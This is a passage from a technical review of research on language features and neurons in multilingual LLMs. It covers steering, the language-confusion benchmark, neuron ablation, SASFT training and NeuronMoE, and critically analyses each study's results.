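| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 45% | 91% | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

One SAE feature was almost as good as a prompt for choosing the language and far better than the neurons. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the feature, because the researchers tried the top three features in every layer and reported the one that did best on the task.

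Translation BLEU scores were much lower with steering than with prompting. Zwirner and colleagues attribute this mainly to extra text. The steered models often translated the sentence and then continued with another English sentence or a long string of digits, which BLEU penalises. Cutting off each output after the translation would show how much of the drop comes from the extra text. It probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because some of the translations contain mistakes. One German example begins *Auf Montag* where a German speaker would write *Am Montag* ("on Monday").

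In the second task, Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. Each language had 100 questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct. The last column counts only the answers in the requested language.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct and in the right language | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
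| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Combining steering with prompting more than doubled the share of correct German answers compared with either method alone. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model answering in German more often. Among answers in the right language, steering alone was slightly less accurate than prompting alone in all three languages, and Spanish was the only language in which the combination was clearly no worse than prompting alone.

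The last column allows only a rough comparison, because it covers a different set of questions for each method. Only 20 of the prompted Chinese answers were in Chinese, and those may have been answers to the easier questions. Zwirner and colleagues don't report how many of the questions the model could answer correctly in English. That figure would show whether changing language made the steered model less accurate or whether it couldn't answer those questions in English either.

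## Training experiments that use language features

Steering has to run every time a model generates text, whereas training changes the weights permanently. Several groups have used language features or neurons to decide what to train. This has worked well for keeping a model's output in the right language, but has so far done little to improve its answers.

### How researchers measure language confusion

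*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term language confusion and the benchmark that most later work uses. Unlike the deliberate language mixing of bilingual people, language confusion is an error. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may answer entirely in English, write some lines in English, or insert single English words into Arabic sentences.

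The benchmark covers 15 languages. In its 2,600 monolingual prompts, the answer should be in the language of the prompt. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for an answer in a different language. Let $R$ be the set of answers, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong word. The line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}.$$

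The word-level pass rate (WPR) excludes answers that fail the line-level check, so it means little without the line-level pass rate (LPR). If 99 of 100 Arabic prompts get English answers and the other gets an answer entirely in Arabic, LPR is 1% and WPR is 100%.

Papers also use the same name for different quantities. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models against language confusion, defines WPR as the share of words written in the target language's characters. If a model writes 100 answers of 100 words each, and ten of them contain one foreign word, WPR is 90% by the 2024 definition and 99.9% by the *TLPO* definition.

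The 2024 results show that instruction tuning can cause or correct language confusion. The table gives the average LPR, in percent, on monolingual prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

A base model can pass by continuing the prompt in the same language without answering it, so the base models' scores need careful interpretation. To find out why the tuned models differ, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R. English-only instruction data lowered its monolingual LPR over all 15 languages from 86.2% to 77.8%, whereas a mixture with only 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%. For English prompts that asked for another language, both kinds of data gave an LPR of about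 78%.

Later tuned models do much better. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct passed on 99.0% of the monolingual prompts, compared with 46.0% for its predecessor. It passed on only 81.4% of the prompts that asked for another language. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for stray Chinese characters in answers from instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The characters appeared in a few percent of answers at most, most often when the prompt was in Thai or Arabic. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for the chat models of late 2026.

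### Neurons behind the switch to English

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) compared two tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one with mostly English instruction tuning and the other with further tuning on multilingual chats. On the same benchmark, the English-centred version wrote 39.9% of its lines in the right language and the multilingual version wrote 98.0%.

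The first experiment focused on the confusion point, which is the first token in the wrong language. Replacing it with the token that the multilingual model produced for the same prompt raised the English-centred model's accuracy to 73.3%. Much of the confusion therefore depends on this one token, after which the model tends to continue in that token's language.

Next, the researchers applied the tuned lens to prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens ranked highest through the early and middle layers. In the last few layers, tokens of the prompt's language overtook English when the model went on to answer in that language, but English stayed ahead when the model switched to English. Some difference between the two groups near the output was inevitable, because they had sorted the answers by the language the model wrote.

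They then scored each feed-forward neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong token $w$. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block and $\mathbf{v}$ is the neuron's contribution,

$$\mathrm{Imp}(\mathbf{v}) = \log p(w\mid \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}) - \log p(w\mid \mathbf{h}).$$

The most important neurons were mostly in the final layers. The formula favours this result because it applies the unembedding matrix directly, so it leaves out any effect an early neuron has through later layers.

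Setting neurons to zero is a better test. For each language, Nie and colleagues zeroed 100 neurons in the English-centred model, choosing them in one of three ways. The table shows average line accuracy over the 14 non-English languages.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Most often among the 300 most important | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
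| Largest fall in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The null result for the most frequent neurons is a useful control because it shows that removing an arbitrary set of 100 influential neurons is not enough. The removals that succeeded also worked on prompts from a different source than the one used to find the neurons.

The edited model comes within five points of the multilingual one only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that editing neurons matches multilingual tuning for most languages. In Korean the edited model reaches 40.3% against 100%, and in Japanese 50.0% against 95.8%. The best selection method also needs the multilingual model for comparison, so anyone able to use the method already has a better model. The method is useful because it shows that multilingual tuning weakens a small group of neurons that push the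 model towards English.

### Penalising the intruding language's features

SASFT (sparse autoencoder-guided supervised fine-tuning) builds a similar correction into training. It uses a feature's pre-activation $f_s(\mathbf{x})$, which is the encoder's output before the nonlinear function and, unlike the activation, can be negative.

Deng and colleagues found that, in the five tuned models, the pre-activation of the top Chinese feature was higher just before an unexpected Chinese token than a few tokens earlier. Subtracting the feature's direction at that point in the last layer made the models switch to Chinese less often, though the subtraction had to be large. Subtracting the English direction had little effect. Because little besides the unembedding follows the last layer, subtracting the Chinese direction probably works mainly by lowering the scores of Chinese tokens.

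For training, the researchers choose a language $L$ that the model should not slip into and find its features $S_L$ with the group's earlier difference-in-means ranking. They then add a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j\neq L}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\in D_j}\left[\sum_{s\in S_L}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(\mathbf{x})-\alpha_{s,j}\big)\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}.$$

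Here $D_j$ contains the hidden states for training text in another language $j$, and $\alpha_{s,j}$ is the feature's average pre-activation on that language, estimated in advance. If a Chinese feature's pre-activation averages −2 on Thai text, a Thai token with a pre-activation of 1 adds 3 to the loss, and one with a pre-activation of −3 adds nothing.

The paper presents the term as a limit on excessive values, but setting the limit at the average makes it strict. If the values are spread evenly around their mean, half of all ordinary Thai tokens exceed it, so training pushes down the whole distribution. This strictness seems to help. In one setting, the average threshold lowered switching to Russian in Gemma 2 2B from 0.57% to 0.22% of answers, whereas a threshold of zero raised it to 0.90%.

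The experiments start from five base models and use the top two features in each of the last two layers. The training sets have about 110,000 or 210,000 examples. Nearly half are in English and nearly half are in the language to avoid, with only about 1,000 in each of the other main languages. The test is demanding because the data make the model more likely to use the unwanted language.

The researchers then prompted each model in three other languages, took eight answers per prompt and counted the answers that contained any character in the unwanted script. The table shows the percentage of such answers after ordinary fine-tuning and after SASFT, both with the larger training sets.

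| Base model | Switches to Chinese | Switches to Russian | Switches to Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

Across both training set sizes, switching fell in all 30 settings, and by more than half in 23. Some of the percentages are based on very few answers with switching. For example, the 79% reduction for Gemma 2 9B with the smaller Russian set means a drop from about 14 such answers to 3, out of more than 27,000 answers.

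In the most informative comparison, SASFT had a lower switching rate in all 30 settings than a simpler penalty on the probability of every token in the unwanted language. This is good evidence that the internal features offer something the output tokens alone do not. In 28 settings, SASFT also beat reinforcement learning with a reward for using the right language.

Deng and colleagues also trained models to raise the features of the language they should be using. On Thai prompts, this didn't reduce switches to Chinese in either of the two models tested. It helped with some Arabic prompts, but lowering the unwanted language's features always worked at least as well.

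The features might depend on the particular autoencoder, which would be a weakness of the method. In a comparison of six Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths and sparsity, the top Chinese and Korean features usually had very similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.85. In one layer, though, two of the Chinese features had a similarity of only 0.53.

SASFT had little effect on general benchmarks on average. Across the 30 settings, average accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on MGSM was 0.2 points higher. Translation quality on FLORES-200 fell by 0.6 BLEU on average, but a few losses were large. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 30.5 to 22.9 BLEU with the larger Russian set, and Qwen3 8B lost about 4 points with both Korean sets.

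The large drop may have occurred because translating into Russian requires the Russian features to rise right after a prompt in another language, which the added loss discourages. But Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.5 BLEU with the smaller Russian set, so the drop may also come from an unlucky training run.

### Training only the language neurons

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether language neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They fine-tuned the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD. In XQuAD, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They tested the models on XNLI in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and on XQuAD in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese.

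The first experiment replaced the values of the target language's neurons at test time with a constant, such as their mean or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language. With neurons selected by LAPE, the largest gain on XNLI in Llama was 0.4 points, in Urdu. On XQuAD, using the mean raised the share of exactly correct answers in Hindi from 38% to 40%, but lowered it in Chinese from 56% to 10%.

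A constant is a poor way to strengthen a language signal. A neuron's value at token $t$ is

$$a_j(t) = \mu_j + \delta_j(t),$$

where $\mu_j$ is its mean on the language. On Chinese text the mean is already present, so replacing the value with $\mu_j$ adds nothing on average and erases $\delta_j(t)$, everything the neuron contributes about the particular word. The 90th percentile does raise the average, but it erases the variation too. Mondal and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that these neurons also carry information about the task.

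They also tried selecting the neurons that most often take high values in one language. This method doesn't compare languages, so it can select neurons that are just as active in all of them. Its failure to help is therefore weak evidence about language-specific neurons.

The paper reports that setting the LAPE neurons to zero raised perplexity without much harm to task performance. That is true of XNLI, where Llama's accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, however, exactly correct answers fell by 9 points in Vietnamese, 15 in Hindi and 23 in Chinese. An XNLI answer is one of three labels, whereas an XQuAD answer is a phrase in the target language, so the neurons may matter more when the model has to handle the exact words.

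The second experiment restricted training to the language neurons. It used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, the product of two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. A mask $M$ of zeros and ones then limits the addition to the selected neurons:

$$\mathbf{y} = \big(W + M\odot(BA)\big)\mathbf{x}.$$

The researchers trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons, or both. In Llama, accuracy on Vietnamese XNLI was 80.1% or 80.2% in all three cases, compared with 80.5% without neuron training and 80.1% with randomly chosen neurons. The results for Hindi and Urdu varied just as little.

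The design made a gain unlikely. Every version also trained the attention layers and the classifier, which could learn the task without any help from the neurons. A more basic problem is that the task examples were all in English. A feed-forward block's output is $\mathbf{y}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{w}_j$, so the gradient for a neuron's output weights is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{w}_j} = a_j\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{y}}.$$

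A Vietnamese neuron is nearly inactive on English text, so training on English examples hardly changes it. Those examples do change English neurons, but these are mostly inactive on Vietnamese text, so the change has little effect there. A skill can transfer between languages only through parts of the model that are active in both, and this selection method was designed to avoid those parts.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against one way of transferring skills from English, but it doesn't show what would happen if researchers trained Vietnamese neurons on Vietnamese examples. Other researchers have studied neurons that languages share. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses the overlap to choose a bridge language for the prompt. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes two types of neurons in Llama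 3 8B that move hidden states between the regions for different languages. LAPE would miss many neurons of one type, because the paper reports that they are mostly not language-specific.

### Adding capacity where the neurons are

Researchers can also use language neurons to decide where to make a model larger. *NeuronMoE* (Li and Yanaka, 2026) extended the base model Llama 3.2 3B to Greek, Turkish and Hungarian with a mixture of experts. In this design, a layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. The original weights stay frozen while the new experts train on 2 billion tokens of the new language.

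To decide how many experts each layer gets, the researchers take the 1,000 most language-specific neurons for English and for the new language, using the average-precision score of Kojima and colleagues. If $S_l$ is the number of different neurons from both lists in layer $l$, the layer gets

$$E_l = 1 + \mathrm{round}\!\left(5\cdot\frac{S_l-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}\right)$$

experts, or between one and six. For Greek, the first layer has 342 such neurons, the most of any layer, and the smallest count is 6. A late layer with 238 neurons therefore gets four experts, while most of the middle layers get one.

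The comparison method, LayerMoE, gives more experts to layers whose attention parts represent the languages less similarly. It uses 84 experts, while NeuronMoE uses 47 to 50. The table shows percentage accuracy in the new language. ARC and MMLU contain exam questions, Belebele tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Language | Model | Experts | ARC | Belebele | HellaSwag | MMLU |
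|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | Original | – | 31.9 | 65.2 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Greek | LayerMoE | 84 | 37.5 | 67.3 | 52.4 | 44.1 |
| Greek | NeuronMoE | 49 | 35.0 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 43.7 |
| Turkish | Original | – | 33.6 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| Turkish | LayerMoE | 84 | 36.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| Turkish | NeuronMoE | 50 | 34.5 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 43.4 |
| Hungarian | Original | – | 34.9 | 59.7 | 44.6 | 43.7 |
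| Hungarian | LayerMoE | 84 | 39.7 | 64.2 | 51.7 | 44.9 |
| Hungarian | NeuronMoE | 47 | 37.7 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 44.3 |

NeuronMoE scores lower than LayerMoE in all 12 comparisons, although Li and Yanaka call the two comparable. Its average gain over the original model is only about 60% of LayerMoE's, and it does slightly worse than the original on Greek reading. It retained English slightly better than LayerMoE after the Greek training, as one would expect from adding fewer experts.

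It is unclear whether the neuron counts helped, because the study has no model with about 49 experts placed evenly or at random. The closest control, which used only the English neurons to place 37 experts, did slightly worse in Greek on three of the four tests, but it also had 12 fewer experts. Each result comes from a single training run.

The counts are also an odd basis for deciding where to add experts for Greek. The first layer received six experts because of its neuron count, but 322 of those neurons are English and only 21 are Greek. After training, Greek-specific neurons were concentrated in the late layers, which the paper presents as support for its allocation. This reasoning is partly circular because those layers had already received most of the remaining extra experts.

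### Why the right language does not bring better answers

If $p$ is the probability that an answer is in the requested language and $c$ is the probability that such an answer is correct, the share of useful answers is $pc$. Training can greatly raise $p$ without affecting $c$. In Llama 3, zeroing 100 neurons more than doubled the share of lines in the right language, while average accuracy on XNLI fell from 46.4% to 44.9%.

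When $p$ is already high, raising it further can hardly affect the total. In most of the SASFT settings, fewer than 1% of answers contained a switch, so removing every switch could raise a benchmark score by less than one percentage point, even if all those answers had been wrong. Flat benchmark scores are therefore expected, and are weak evidence about whether the features matter for content.

The two quantities probably also need different amounts of data. Every multilingual chat teaches the same rule, that the answer should match the language of the prompt, and a model can apply it to any subject. This would explain why Marchisio and colleagues needed only 10% multilingual data to fix most of the problem. No single rule like this covers facts and skills. Tiny Aya's invented biography for Ayutthaya was entirely in Thai, so a loss on the features of other languages would have corrected almost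 nothing.

Content can also improve while the language neurons barely change, as happened on French mathematics problems in Zhang and colleagues' alignment experiments.
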